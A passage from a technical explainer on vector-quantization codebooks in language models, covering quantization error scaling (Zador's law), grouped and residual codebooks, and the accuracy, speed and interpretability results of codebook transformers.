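| One pool of 24 units | 4 bits | 36 bits | 40 bits |

Four pools of six units can produce 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, while a single pool of 24 units can produce only 24. Each of the four pools came to represent the height of one segment of the curve. Another version, in which each pool received only its own vertical strip of the image, needed 5 bits more than the cooperating pools because it couldn't blend the segments smoothly. The images were a favourable case because the researchers had built them from independently chosen heights.

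Because the pools cooperate, the best unit in one pool depends on the winners in the others, so an exact search has to consider all m^g combinations. Hinton and Zemel therefore let each pool choose independently at random, with probabilities computed from the input. This approximation gives an upper bound on the description length, and training can still lower that bound.

### How fast the error falls as the codebook grows

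Many properties vary continuously, and no finite codebook can represent all their values exactly. What matters then is how quickly the error shrinks as codes are added. Suppose the activation vectors fill a region with d dimensions. If C cells share the region evenly, each has a volume proportional to 1/C and therefore a width proportional to C^(−1/d). The distance from a vector to its code shrinks in proportion to that width, so

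mean squared error ≈ A · C^(−2/d)

where A depends on the data but not on C. This is Zador's law, from a doctoral thesis of the 1960s. In one dimension it is easy to check. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best C codes are the midpoints of C equal intervals, and the formula in Boutoille and Pagès (2026), in *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*, gives a mean squared error of 1/(12C²). Doubling the codebook cuts the error to a quarter.

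More dimensions make the same improvement much more expensive. Halving the squared error multiplies the number of codes by 2^(d/2):

| Dimensions d | Factor by which C must grow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 |
| 38 | 524,288 |

At d = 20, doubling the codebook reduces the squared error by only 7%. Halving the distance between an activation and its code would take about a million times as many codes.

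Placing the codes better changes A but not the exponent. In two dimensions, the best arrangement for evenly spread data has hexagonal cells, and its error is only 4% lower than a square grid's.

The relevant d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary, which can be far smaller than the number of neurons. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension at each layer of six models and finds that it peaks at about 19 to 22 in all of them, including GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a typical range of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 entries. So d = 20 is a reasonable example, but the number of codes needed depends heavily on d. Halving the squared error takes about 6 times as many codes at d = 5 and about half a million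 times as many at d = 38.

These estimates may not apply directly to a codebook. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cautions that researchers first have to decide which intrinsic dimension they mean. Researchers often measure only the last token's vector, because it can hold information about the whole text so far. A codebook, however, has to represent the vectors at every token, and these are often the outputs of a single attention head. A better estimate might come from the codebook itself. In *Estimation of Intrinsic Dimensionality Using High-Rate Vector Quantization*, Raginsky and Lazebnik (2005) use the law in reverse, inferring the dimension from how quantization error depends on codebook size. For example, if ten times as many codes reduce the squared error by 21%, d is about 20.

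### When the law holds

Zador's law describes the best possible codebook as C grows without limit. A trained codebook, especially one with dead codes, can do worse, and at small C the approximation may be poor. The exact statement for squared error, which Aydin (2025), in *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces*, gives in a more general form, is

C^(2/d) × (lowest mean squared error) → Q · (∫ ρ^(d/(d+2)) dx)^((d+2)/d)

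where Q is a constant that depends only on d, and ρ is the density of the data, meaning the probability per unit of d-dimensional volume. There are two conditions:

- Some of the data must have a density in d dimensions. If all of it lies on a thinner set, such as a curve in a plane, ρ is zero and so is the right-hand side. The error then falls faster than C^(−2/d), and a smaller d may give the correct rate.
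- Very long vectors must be rare enough that the average of ‖a‖^(2+δ) is finite for some δ above zero. Boutoille and Pagès note that the lower bound holds without this condition, so long vectors can make the error larger than the formula predicts but never smaller in the limit.

Activation vectors probably lie near a curved surface inside a much larger space. Aydin proves the same law for smooth m-dimensional surfaces, with m in place of d, provided that improbable parts of the data contribute little to the error. Aydin also constructs an example in which the data are bounded but the law fails.

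A language model doesn't meet these conditions exactly. It has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so it can produce only finitely many activation vectors, and a codebook with a code for each would have no error. There are so many possible vectors that the law could still be a good approximation for any practical codebook. The approximation would be poor if the vectors formed tight clusters, because the error would then drop quickly until every cluster had a code. This looks like the case in the first layer of the state-machine model, where eleven codes mostly stand for ten digits.

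Because Tamkin and colleagues choose codes by cosine similarity, extra codes can't remove errors that come from vectors of different lengths. Their models reduce this problem with layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size before it reaches the codebook. They also fine-tune the network together with its codebooks, which can change the distribution of the vectors and therefore the error. The law also covers only distances between vectors, and an error doesn't hurt the model's predictions if it lies in a direction that later layers ignore.

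### Grouped and residual codebooks

A layer with grouped codebooks splits the activation vector into g slices, replaces each slice with a code from a separate codebook, and concatenates the chosen codes. With C codes in each codebook, the layer can output C^g different vectors, so it can carry at most g log₂ C bits.

For example, the vector a = (0.9, 0.5) can be cut into two single numbers, each with its own codebook of 0, 0.5 and 1. The layer can then output nine vectors, but it stores six numbers, as many as the earlier codebook of three two-number codes. For a, it outputs (1, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the earlier codebook. Sixteen codebooks of 10,000 codes each can express 10⁶⁴ vectors, or 213 bits. They take no more storage than one ordinary codebook of 10,000 codes, because each code is a sixteenth as long.

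The squared errors of the slices add up. In the best case, the slices vary independently and each has d/g dimensions, so the total error falls as C^(−2g/d). If T = C^g is the number of expressible vectors, this equals T^(−2/d), which is Zador's law again. *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007) confirms that grouped quantizers achieve the optimal rate for data spread evenly over a cube. Grouping lets the layer store fewer codes for the same error. With d = 20 and ten independent slices, doubling each codebook halves the error, whereas a single codebook would have to grow 1,024-fold to do the same.

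Slices of a real activation vector are unlikely to be independent, because superposition spreads a feature over many neurons. If all 20 directions of variation affect every slice, each slice still has 20 dimensions, and each small codebook needs 1,024 times as many codes. Most of the C^g combinations then never occur.

With residual codebooks, the layer chooses a code for the whole vector, without slicing it, from the first codebook, then a code for the remaining error from the second, and so on, and outputs the sum. In the running example, the first code is (0.7, 0.7), which leaves an error of (0.2, −0.2). If the second codebook contains (0.15, −0.15), the output is (0.85, 0.55) and the squared error falls from 0.08 to 0.005. Again, g codebooks of C codes give up to C^g sums, and storage grows only in proportion to g.

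At d = 20, a second codebook of 1,024 codes could ideally halve the squared error left by the first. This requires the leftover errors to look similar in every cell of the first codebook, because the same second codebook is used for all of them. Choosing one code at a time can also miss the best combination. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the first codebook contains 0 and 1, and the second contains 0 and 0.6. For an input of 0.55, the nearest code in the first codebook is 1, and the best second code is then 0, for a total of 1. The combination 0 + 0.6 is much closer to the input.

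Separate codebooks and a shared codebook with k winners have similar capacities if the total number of codes is the same:

| Design | Codes stored | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One winner from a codebook of 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| One winner from each of 8 codebooks of 1,250 | 10,000 | 82.3 bits |
| Eight winners from a codebook of 10,000 | 10,000 | 91.0 bits |
| One winner from each of 8 codebooks of 10,000 | 80,000 | 106.3 bits |

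### The limit applies at each site

A codebook can be placed at many points in a transformer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. They all add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum that passes through the whole network. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of each head, before the head's output weights project it into the stream. Their larger language model has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it has 384 codebooks.

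For one token, a layer of this model changes the residual stream x as follows:

x ← x + W₁c₁ + W₂c₂ + … + W₁₆c₁₆ + f

Here cᵢ is the output of the codebook on head i, Wᵢ is that head's output matrix, and f is the output of the feedforward block, which has no codebook in this version. No codebook replaces x itself. With k = 1, each head contributes one code, so the layer adds sixteen codes at once, with up to 10⁶⁴ possible combinations. Over 24 layers, the codebooks can carry about 5,100 bits per token, or about 34,900 with k = 8.

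This is cooperative vector quantization on a large scale, with each head as a pool. Two tokens that share a code at one head can still differ at the other 383, so a single code describes only part of the network's state. If different heads represent independent features, the network doesn't need a separate code for every combination of those features.

The codebooks on the heads still restrict the model. Information from other tokens reaches a token's residual stream only through attention, so all of it has to pass through the codes. With k = 1, the limit is 213 bits per layer. The limit doesn't apply to the token's own identity, which enters the stream directly and goes around the codebooks. A codebook on a feedforward block is easier to bypass, because later layers can read from the stream whatever that codebook discarded.

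In the state-machine model, even one site has enough capacity in principle. One code chosen from 10,000 can carry 13.3 bits, while distinguishing the machine's 100 states takes 6.6 bits and distinguishing the 686 valid combinations of a state and the next digit takes 9.4. So if two states share a code at a site, the reason isn't a shortage of codes.

Making the whole state a single code would require quantizing the residual stream itself. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a common size, a codebook of 10,000 codes then couldn't preserve even the current token, because identifying it takes 15.6 bits. Tamkin and colleagues left the stream intact for a different reason. Deep networks are easier to train with an unobstructed path from layer to layer.

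## How are codebooks built into a language model, and what do they cost in performance?

Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into existing language models and continued training until the models could work with the codes. This takes less compute than training a new model from scratch. It also makes the loss of performance easy to measure, because researchers can give the same model the same training without codebooks and compare the results. Tamkin and colleagues released a preprint in October 2023 and presented the work in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The abstracts of both versions describe the loss of performance as modest. The preprint's figures support that description for some of the models but not for others.

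### From an activation vector to a sum of codes

In each transformer layer, codebooks can go on the outputs of the attention heads or on the output of the feedforward block, just before it joins the residual stream. In the larger language model, the stream has 1,024 numbers and each layer has 16 heads, so a head's output and each of its codes have 64 numbers. Each code for a feedforward block has 1,024 numbers. Each codebook has 10,000 codes unless stated otherwise.

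At each site, the layer outputs the sum of the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation vector. In the running example, a = (0.9, 0.5) has a similarity of 0.96 with (0.7, 0.7), 0.87 with (1, 0) and 0.49 with (0, 1). With k = 1, the output is (0.7, 0.7), at a squared distance of 0.08 from a. With k = 2, the output is (0.7, 0.7) + (1, 0) = (1.7, 0.7), and the squared distance is 0.68. The second code makes the match worse because each of these codes is about as long as a. With a higher k, training has to find codes that are shorter or that partly cancel.

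### Two losses

The training loss has two parts:

L = prediction loss + λ · mean squared error between the codebook's output and sg[a]

The prediction loss is the usual one for language models, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The reconstruction loss keeps the codebook's output close to the activation vector. Tamkin and colleagues set λ to 1.

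They added the reconstruction loss because the codes often grew during training, which made training unstable. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a code can grow without becoming less likely to be chosen. In the example with k = 2, the reconstruction loss depends only on the sum of the two chosen codes, so its gradient is (0.8, 0.2) for both. A step of size 0.1 moves them to (0.62, 0.68) and (0.92, −0.02), and the squared distance between their sum and a falls from 0.68 to 0.44.

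This differs from the VQ-VAE in two ways. First, no commitment loss pulls the activation vectors towards the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that blocking this pull was important to avoid damaging the model's abilities. Second, the winning codes also receive gradients from the prediction loss, so they can move to wherever they help predict the next token instead of only following the activation vectors.

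### A test with known states

The first experiments used TokFSM, the artificial dataset used to train the state-machine model. The machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each state has 10 randomly chosen successors. At every step, the machine moves to one of those 10 with equal probability. Each digit is a separate token, so the states 18, 00, 39 become the tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. A full sequence has 128 tokens.

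To predict the next digit, the model must combine two digits into a state, work out which states can follow, and turn those states back into digits. Tamkin and colleagues used a transformer with four layers, each with four attention heads, and a residual stream of 128 numbers.

Even a perfect model would often predict the next token wrongly, because the machine's transitions are random. It would get the first digit of a state right about a quarter of the time and the second about two thirds of the time, for an overall accuracy of roughly 47%. A more informative measure is the share of transitions in the model's generated sequences that the machine allows, which would be 10% for random digits.

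| Codebooks on | k | Codes in each | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
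| Heads and feedforward blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

When only the attention heads have codebooks, selecting only one code per codebook barely reduces performance. This may be because the heads' role in this task is simple. They mainly fetch the other digit of the current state, which has only ten possible values, and the feedforward blocks can still calculate with continuous numbers.

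Adding single-winner codebooks to the feedforward blocks reduces performance much more. More than a third of the generated transitions are then invalid, even though next-token accuracy falls by only about one percentage point. Accuracy depends only on the model's top guess. A model can give some probability to impossible successors without changing that guess, but it will then sometimes generate them.

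Raising k to 128 recovers almost all of the lost performance. But the feedforward output has only 128 numbers, so the layer now has as many active codes as neurons, and each head has 128 active codes for an output of 32 numbers. The codes are still on or off, but a person reading the layer has no fewer items to look at. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of k, because codebook size changes too.

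Tamkin and colleagues chose the model in the third row, with 63.65% valid transitions, to study in detail what the codes mean and whether changing them changes the output. Their clearest evidence on those questions therefore comes from a model that performs much worse on the task than the original.

### Stories and Wikipedia

For ordinary language, Tamkin and colleagues used two models. The smaller has one layer and 21 million parameters (learned numbers), and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories. The larger is a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters from the Pythia series. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset for 20,000 steps of 24 sequences each, or about half a billion tokens.

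| Model | Codebooks on | k | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, before fine-tuning | Nothing | – | 1.82 | 56.22% |
| TinyStories, fine-tuned | Nothing | – | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| TinyStories, fine-tuned | Attention heads | 8 | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| TinyStories, fine-tuned | Feedforward block | 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| WikiText, 410M | Nothing | – | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| WikiText, 410M | Attention heads | 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
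| WikiText, 410M | Attention heads | 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| WikiText, 410M | Feedforward blocks | 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| WikiText, 410M | Feedforward blocks, 16 groups | 64 per group | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| WikiText, 160M | Nothing | – | 2.72 | 46.75% |

On TinyStories, the model with attention codebooks performs better than the original model did before fine-tuning, but worse than the fine-tuned original. The fine-tuned original is the fairer baseline because the codebook model was also fine-tuned. The model with a feedforward codebook performs about as well as that baseline.

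On WikiText, attention codebooks with k = 8 raise the loss from 2.41 to 2.74. A loss of 2.41 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 11 equally likely tokens, and 2.74 to choosing among 15 or 16. A model from the same series with 160 million parameters and no codebooks has a loss of 2.72, so the codebooks cancel out the benefit of having two and a half times as many parameters. With k = 64, the loss is roughly halfway between those of the two models without codebooks.

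Feedforward codebooks with k = 100 are even worse, with a loss of 3.03, although the same k didn't hurt performance on TinyStories. The TinyStories model has a single feedforward block, while the larger model has 24 in a row, so errors from one codebook can affect all the later ones. The larger model's data are also harder, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

Tamkin and colleagues found that increasing k further gave diminishing returns for these blocks. They got better results with grouped codebooks, splitting each feedforward output into 16 slices of 64 numbers. This lowered the loss to 2.57 and raised accuracy by six percentage points. However, the grouped model has 1,024 active codes in each block, compared with 100 before. They also trained its codes with a learning rate ten times higher, which they report made the grouped model 4–5% more accurate than the default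 rate did. Much of the improvement may therefore be due to the learning rate.

None of these WikiText models had codebooks on both the heads and the feedforward blocks. In each model, half of the components kept their continuous outputs, and the residual stream was continuous throughout. Tamkin and colleagues found it surprising that networks could work under such a strong constraint, and suggested that the computation inside them is sparse, or can be made so. The WikiText results only weakly support this, because a model with codebooks on its heads can still do dense computation in its feedforward blocks.

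### Is the loss really under 5%?

Tamkin and colleagues write in a summary for the research organisation FAR AI that next-token accuracy usually drops by less than 5%, even when the codebook reduces the information in an activation vector more than 100-fold.

On WikiText, the 5% figure is right for three of the four codebook models if it means percentage points of accuracy. Attention codebooks lose 3.8 points with k = 8 and 2.1 with k = 64. Grouped feedforward codebooks also lose 2.1 points, and ungrouped ones lose 8.1. The 3.8-point loss is 7.6% of the original model's accuracy.

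The factor of 100 is harder to match to these models. The codebooks with k = 8 are on attention heads, whose outputs have 64 numbers at 16 bits each, or 1,024 bits. Eight codes carry 91 bits, so the reduction is about elevenfold. The factor of 100 would fit if the vector had 1,024 numbers instead of 64. With k = 64 the reduction is less than twofold, and for the ungrouped feedforward codebooks it is about twentyfold. Among the TokFSM and WikiText models, only the feedforward codebooks with k = 1 on TokFSM compress the vector more than a hundredfold. That model keeps its next-token accuracy, but the transitions it generates are often invalid.

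### Results with a single winner

All the accuracy figures for natural language are for models with k = 8 or more. The only figures for k = 1 are from TokFSM, where accuracy barely fell with codebooks on the attention heads alone but fell a great deal with codebooks on both the heads and the feedforward blocks. Tamkin and colleagues also trained a TinyStories model with k = 1, but they used it to show how unevenly the model uses its codes and didn't report its accuracy.

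A later experiment suggests that choosing only one code per activation hurts performance when information can't bypass the codebook. *CodeUnlearn* (Wu, Dossou and Liu, 2024) adapted the method to make a model forget chosen topics. It placed one codebook after the attention output had joined the residual stream, so that information couldn't bypass the codes through the stream at that point. An encoder first expands the vector to a higher dimension, and a decoder converts the chosen codes back. The codebook was trained with the rest of the model so that nobody could restore the forgotten information simply by removing it.

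Wu and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly with only one active code, and concluded that a single code couldn't capture the complexity of the activations. So they used several codes at once, accepting that this might make the codes somewhat less clear. Their finding is consistent with the argument that a single code has too little capacity to replace the whole residual stream.

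### How much depends on retraining the model

Tamkin and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the training procedure, with codebooks on the attention heads in every run. The figures are next-token accuracy for the two language datasets and valid transitions for TokFSM.

| Training | TinyStories | TokFSM | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, everything trained | 57.91% | 96.39% | 46.16% |
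| Random starting weights, everything trained | 55.67% | 52.35% | 38.53% |
| Frozen model, codebooks trained with the prediction loss | 47.08% | 58.48% | 31.22% |
| Frozen model, codebooks trained only to reconstruct | 51.73% | 43.44% | 28.35% |

Adding codebooks to a frozen model lowers its accuracy on WikiText from 50.52% to 31.22% or 28.35%, depending on the loss function. The model keeps most of its performance only if its other weights can adapt to the codes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the codes therefore describe a new network, which may work differently from the original.

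The results for random starting weights are harder to interpret. On TokFSM, an ordinary network learns the task almost perfectly, while a network that has codebooks from the start reaches only 52.35%, so the codebooks seem to make learning harder. On WikiText, the network with random starting weights also had no pretraining. The comparison doesn't include a randomly initialized network without codebooks, so we can't tell how much the codebooks lower performance and how much the missing pretraining does. Tamkin and colleagues also didn't tune the settings thoroughly for each variant, which may be why, on TinyStories, codebooks trained only to reconstruct did better than codebooks trained to predict.

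Other researchers have avoided the loss of accuracy by leaving the codes out of the model's calculations. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) both train a separate VQ-VAE on activation vectors from a frozen language model. The model's predictions stay the same, and the codes describe the original network. But such a codebook isn't a bottleneck, because information that the codes miss still reaches the later layers. A person who reads only the codes can therefore overlook something that the model uses.

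Codebook size still matters in this setting. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) compares several sizes on the language model RoBERTa's activations for film reviews. With 50 codes, different concepts had to share a code, while codebooks of 800 or 1,200 left many codes underused. A codebook of 400 was a reasonable compromise, and its effective number of codes was about 139.

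### Slower generation

Codebooks also make a model slower, because it has to search each codebook for the codes that best match an activation vector. In the 410-million-parameter model, codebooks on all 384 heads add 384 × 10,000 × 64, or about 246 million, parameters. A direct search compares each vector with every code in its codebook, so it uses all these parameters for every token. FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, can find the best codes without making every comparison explicitly.

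Tamkin and colleagues measured generation speed on one A100 graphics processor:

| Model | 70M parameters, tokens per second | 410M parameters, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 57.5 | 14.8 |
| Codebooks with FAISS | 37.4 (34.9% slower) | 7.2 (51.5% slower) |
| Codebooks without FAISS | 27.9 (51.5% slower) | 4.6 (68.9% slower) |

The slowdown is greater for the larger model, with or without FAISS. Tamkin and colleagues argue that the models are still fast enough for real-time use and that better software could narrow the gap. They also point out that a codebook needs only one large matrix multiplication, to score the codes, because its output is the sum of just k codes. Some SAEs need a second one to compute a weighted sum over all their directions. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which proposes another way to make a transformer's activations sparse, criticizes codebooks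 for slowing the model and for changing the standard architecture substantially, which makes the models harder to use with existing software.

### Predicting concepts with codes

As of October 2026, the largest published language model with codebooks in every layer appears to have 410 million parameters. Some 2026 papers describe larger language models trained with discrete codes, but those codes serve other purposes.

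*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, ConceptLM, which is trained to predict several tokens ahead in a compressed form. The model averages the activation vectors of four neighbouring tokens into one vector, which the paper calls a concept. It cuts the concept into slices, one for each attention head, and gives each slice a codebook of 64 codes. Two extra transformer layers use the earlier concepts to predict the next one.

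For each slice, the model computes a weight for every one of the 64 codes and predicts their weighted sum, rather than choosing a single code. It then adds the result to the tokens' continuous activation vectors. As in the blends that van den Oord and colleagues tried, the graded weights can carry much more information than a single choice of code. The original token vectors also reach the later layers directly. The codes are therefore not a bottleneck, and the model's good performance doesn't show that a language model can do well with a bottleneck.

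Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. At that size, ConceptLM averaged 45.1% on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the ordinary model and 43.5% for an ordinary model with two more layers. ContextLM, a similar model without a codebook, averaged 45.0% and predicted text slightly better on average. The gap between the two was larger at 160 million parameters, where ConceptLM averaged 42.9% and ContextLM 42.0%. Liu and colleagues also added the method to an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further. It averaged 47.6%, compared with 47.5% for the same model given the same further training without the added layers. At the larger sizes, most of the benefit seems to come from predicting further ahead, and little from the codes themselves.

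### Reasoning in codes

Another group of methods uses codes to shorten a model's reasoning. Language models often solve problems better if they write out intermediate steps before answering, but this takes many tokens. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write these steps as a shorter sequence of codes.

Chang and colleagues first turn written reasoning into an image and use a visual encoder to compress the image into a sequence of vectors. They replace each vector with the nearest code in a codebook, after adding a little random noise so that more of the codes get used. A decoder learns to recover the original text from the codes. They then add every code to the language model's vocabulary as a new token. The model learns to produce a sequence of these tokens and then an answer, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning.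 The reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and also rewards the model if another model can reach the right answer from the decoded text of its reasoning.

At each reasoning step, the model chooses a single code, but it makes this choice at its output. Within each step, the activation vectors are as continuous as in any other language model. The discrete steps limit what the model can pass from one step to the next, just as written words do, because the problem and the codes so far determine all the activation vectors computed from them. Reading the codes can therefore reveal the intermediate results that the model writes down, but not how the layers computed them.

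Chang and colleagues report that their method compresses reasoning up to 20 times and is more accurate than earlier methods that reason without words, in models from 1 to 8 billion parameters. But those earlier methods were not very accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning got 83.1% right with about 120 tokens of reasoning per problem, while CoLaR, one of the earlier methods, got 40.0% right with about 40 tokens.

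*Thinking Without Words* (2026) adds new tokens with no prior meaning to the vocabulary, instead of creating codes with vector quantization, and trains the model to reason with them. The tokens don't have to reproduce a written explanation, so the model can find reasoning steps that nobody wrote down. The choice of tokens is again discrete only at the output, and the layers inside the model have no codebooks.

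## Does each learned code stand for one thing?

If unrelated kinds of input activate the same code, a person who sees that code can't tell which was present. When researchers know the true labels of the inputs, such as the phonemes in a recording or the states of an artificial machine, they can count how often this happens. Nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary text, so the evidence there comes from hand-picked features, ratings, and experiments that remove a code's direction from an activation vector.

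### Speech codes and phonemes

In an early test, van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on raw speech audio, with 128 codes and one code chosen for every 40 milliseconds. The training data had no labels for phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words. They then matched each code with the phoneme that occurred most often when it was active, and used this match to guess the phoneme from the code alone. With 41 phonemes to choose from, the guess was right 49.3% of the time. Random codes would do no better than always guessing the most common phoneme, which is right 7.2% of the time.

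The codes are therefore closely related to phonemes, but the active code was matched with the wrong phoneme about half of the time. For example, a code that is active 60 times for "s" and 40 times for "z" counts as a code for "s" and gives 40 wrong guesses. Some errors may come from stretches of sound that span the end of one phoneme and the start of the next. Van den Oord and colleagues also note that a code's meaning might depend on the codes before it, in which case a mapping that used those earlier codes would be more accurate. But a person would then have to read several codes together to know what any one meant.

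In another speech experiment, the decoder received the speaker's identity as well as the codes. When the researchers encoded one person's speech and decoded it with another person's identity, the words stayed the same and the voice changed, so the codes had the same meaning for different speakers. This is probably because the decoder didn't need the codes to identify the speaker, so they could be used to represent the content.

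### Codes for the states of a known machine

TokFSM, the artificial dataset built from a machine with 100 states, allows a more exact test because researchers know the true state at every token. Tamkin and colleagues examined the k = 1 model with codebooks on both the attention heads and the feedforward blocks. In the last three feedforward layers, they found state codes, each active on the second digit of a particular state. For example, one code in the third layer is active on the 0 of state 40. They also found codes for a particular digit after a particular state; 686 such combinations are valid.

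Other codes were harder to explain. Several attention heads had codes that each stood for all the states beginning with a particular digit, such as 51, 52 and 53. Such a code is easy to describe, but the states share only that digit, because the machine's transitions are random. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the code may be an intermediate step towards identifying the state, or a leftover with no use. They could not recognize any pattern in some of the other codes.

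Precision and recall were used to measure how well the state codes pick out their states. Suppose a state occurs 50 times and a code is active 40 times, 38 of them for that state. The code's precision is 38/40, or 95%, and its recall is 38/50, or 76%. A neuron has graded values, so it needs a threshold before it can classify anything. For a fair comparison, the neuron should also detect 38 of the 50 occurrences at that threshold, matching the code's recall. If 54 of the neuron's values are above the threshold, its precision is 38/54, or 70%.

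Tamkin and colleagues compared each state code with the neuron that had the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the neurons averaged 70.5%. At those precisions, a code has about 3 false activations for every 100 correct ones, and a neuron has about 42.

The 97.1% figure applies only to codes that the researchers had already identified as state codes, so it leaves out the codes with no recognizable pattern. Individual neurons are also a weak comparison. Each feedforward block outputs only 128 numbers, and if the network uses superposition, it spreads each state over many of them. We would then expect no single neuron to identify a state well, even if a weighted sum of neurons did so perfectly. Comparing the codes with SAE directions or a trained linear classifier would have been a harder test.

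Purity is a stricter measure than precision. A code is pure if it is active for only one state, or only one combination of a state and a digit. A code that is active 99 times for state 40 and once for state 41 has 99% precision but isn't pure. Tamkin and colleagues ran the model on the possible first two and three digits of a sequence. They found very high purity in what they call the first layer and lower purity in later layers.

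This "first layer" is probably the second of the model's four, because the 11 active codes in the first feedforward codebook mostly stand for single digits. A code for the digit 0 is active for all ten states that end in 0, so it can't be pure in this sense.

In the last layer, some sharing of codes is unavoidable. Its feedforward codebook has 247 active codes for 686 combinations of a state and a digit, so each code would have to cover 2.8 combinations on average even if the codes represented nothing else. But the second and third layers have 1,027 and 943 active codes, enough for every state and every combination to have its own, so any sharing there must have another cause. States that shared a code tended to have similar distributions over the next token, so the network doesn't merge them at random.

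The purity test covers only the start of a sequence. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a layer can hold different information at different positions, for instance at the first and second digits of a state. A code that is pure at the start could therefore be active for something else later.

### Features of ordinary text

In the 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months after a preposition, names starting with B, years in the 2000s and units of area. The one-layer model trained on children's stories had codes for negative emotions and for fire. It also had a code for fighting that might be active on the word "the" but not on the neighbouring "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information in nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention. Someone who looks only at the word where a code is active could then miss what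 the code stands for.

They tested a set of codes in the larger model using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For example, for a code that seemed active on years beginning with 2, they wrote an expression that matches a 2 followed by three digits. They treated each expression's matches as the correct answers, measured the code's precision and recall, and searched all the neurons for the one with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than that of these neurons, which appears to mean percentage points.

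The test favours the codes because Tamkin and colleagues first collected codes that looked interpretable and then wrote expressions to fit them. If they had started with the most interpretable neurons instead, the neurons might well have outperformed the codes. They acknowledge the possible bias and argue that searching every neuron reduces it. The search does make it unlikely that they overlooked a good neuron, but they still tested only features already known to have a good code. A fairer test would fix the list of features beforehand, or draw codes at random and check how many have a clear meaning.

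They add that the expressions are imperfect. The one for countries, for example, includes only some countries, so a correct code can be marked wrong. This probably lowers the measured precision of both codes and neurons. The model in this test also had eight codes active at once in every attention head (k = 8), so the results can't show how clear the codes would be with only one active per head.

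Tamkin and colleagues could understand the majority of codes in single-layer models, but they couldn't understand many of the codes in larger models. This informal remark in the paper's discussion of future work is the closest thing to a random sample. They don't give a count. They suggest that larger codebooks might help, since a larger model represents more features.

### Fitting a codebook to a frozen model

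Two later methods leave the language model unchanged and fit a codebook to its activation vectors. The same four researchers developed both methods, CLVQ-VAE in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* and VQLC in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. Each method assigns each token one of 400 codes, so a code can carry at most 8.6 bits, and many codes will have to be broad.

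Both k-means and a VQ-VAE can sort activation vectors into 400 groups, and both update their codes with the moving-average version of k-means. The main difference is that k-means groups the vectors as they are, while a VQ-VAE has a trainable encoder that can learn to rearrange them so that the codes lose less of the information the decoder needs.

VQLC's encoder is a linear transformation plus a small nonlinear correction. Removing the correction made the results only slightly worse in the four settings where the researchers tried it. VQLC also starts with codes that are far apart and restarts dead ones. On 500,000 activation vectors, it used 2.5 GB of memory and took nine minutes, while k-means used 17.5 GB and took seven minutes. VQLC saves memory by working in batches, so a batch version of k-means should save about as much.

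CLVQ-VAE takes activation vectors from layer 8 of a model and learns to predict the vectors in layer 12. Its encoder mixes the original vector a with a transformed one:

z = (1 − α)a + α · LN(Wa + b)

Here LN is layer normalization, and W, b and α are learned, with α between 0 and 0.5. With α = 0, the encoder would leave the vectors unchanged, and each code would be an average of layer 8 vectors, as in k-means, regardless of layer 12. In training, α rose from about 0.28 to 0.45, so layer 12 could influence which vectors shared a code.

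During training, CLVQ-VAE chooses at random among the five nearest codes, favouring closer ones, which keeps more of the codebook in use. Its decoder also receives the encoder's outputs from before the codebook, so it could predict layer 12 well even if the codes left out something important. A low reconstruction error therefore isn't evidence that the codes are complete.

### Removing a code's direction

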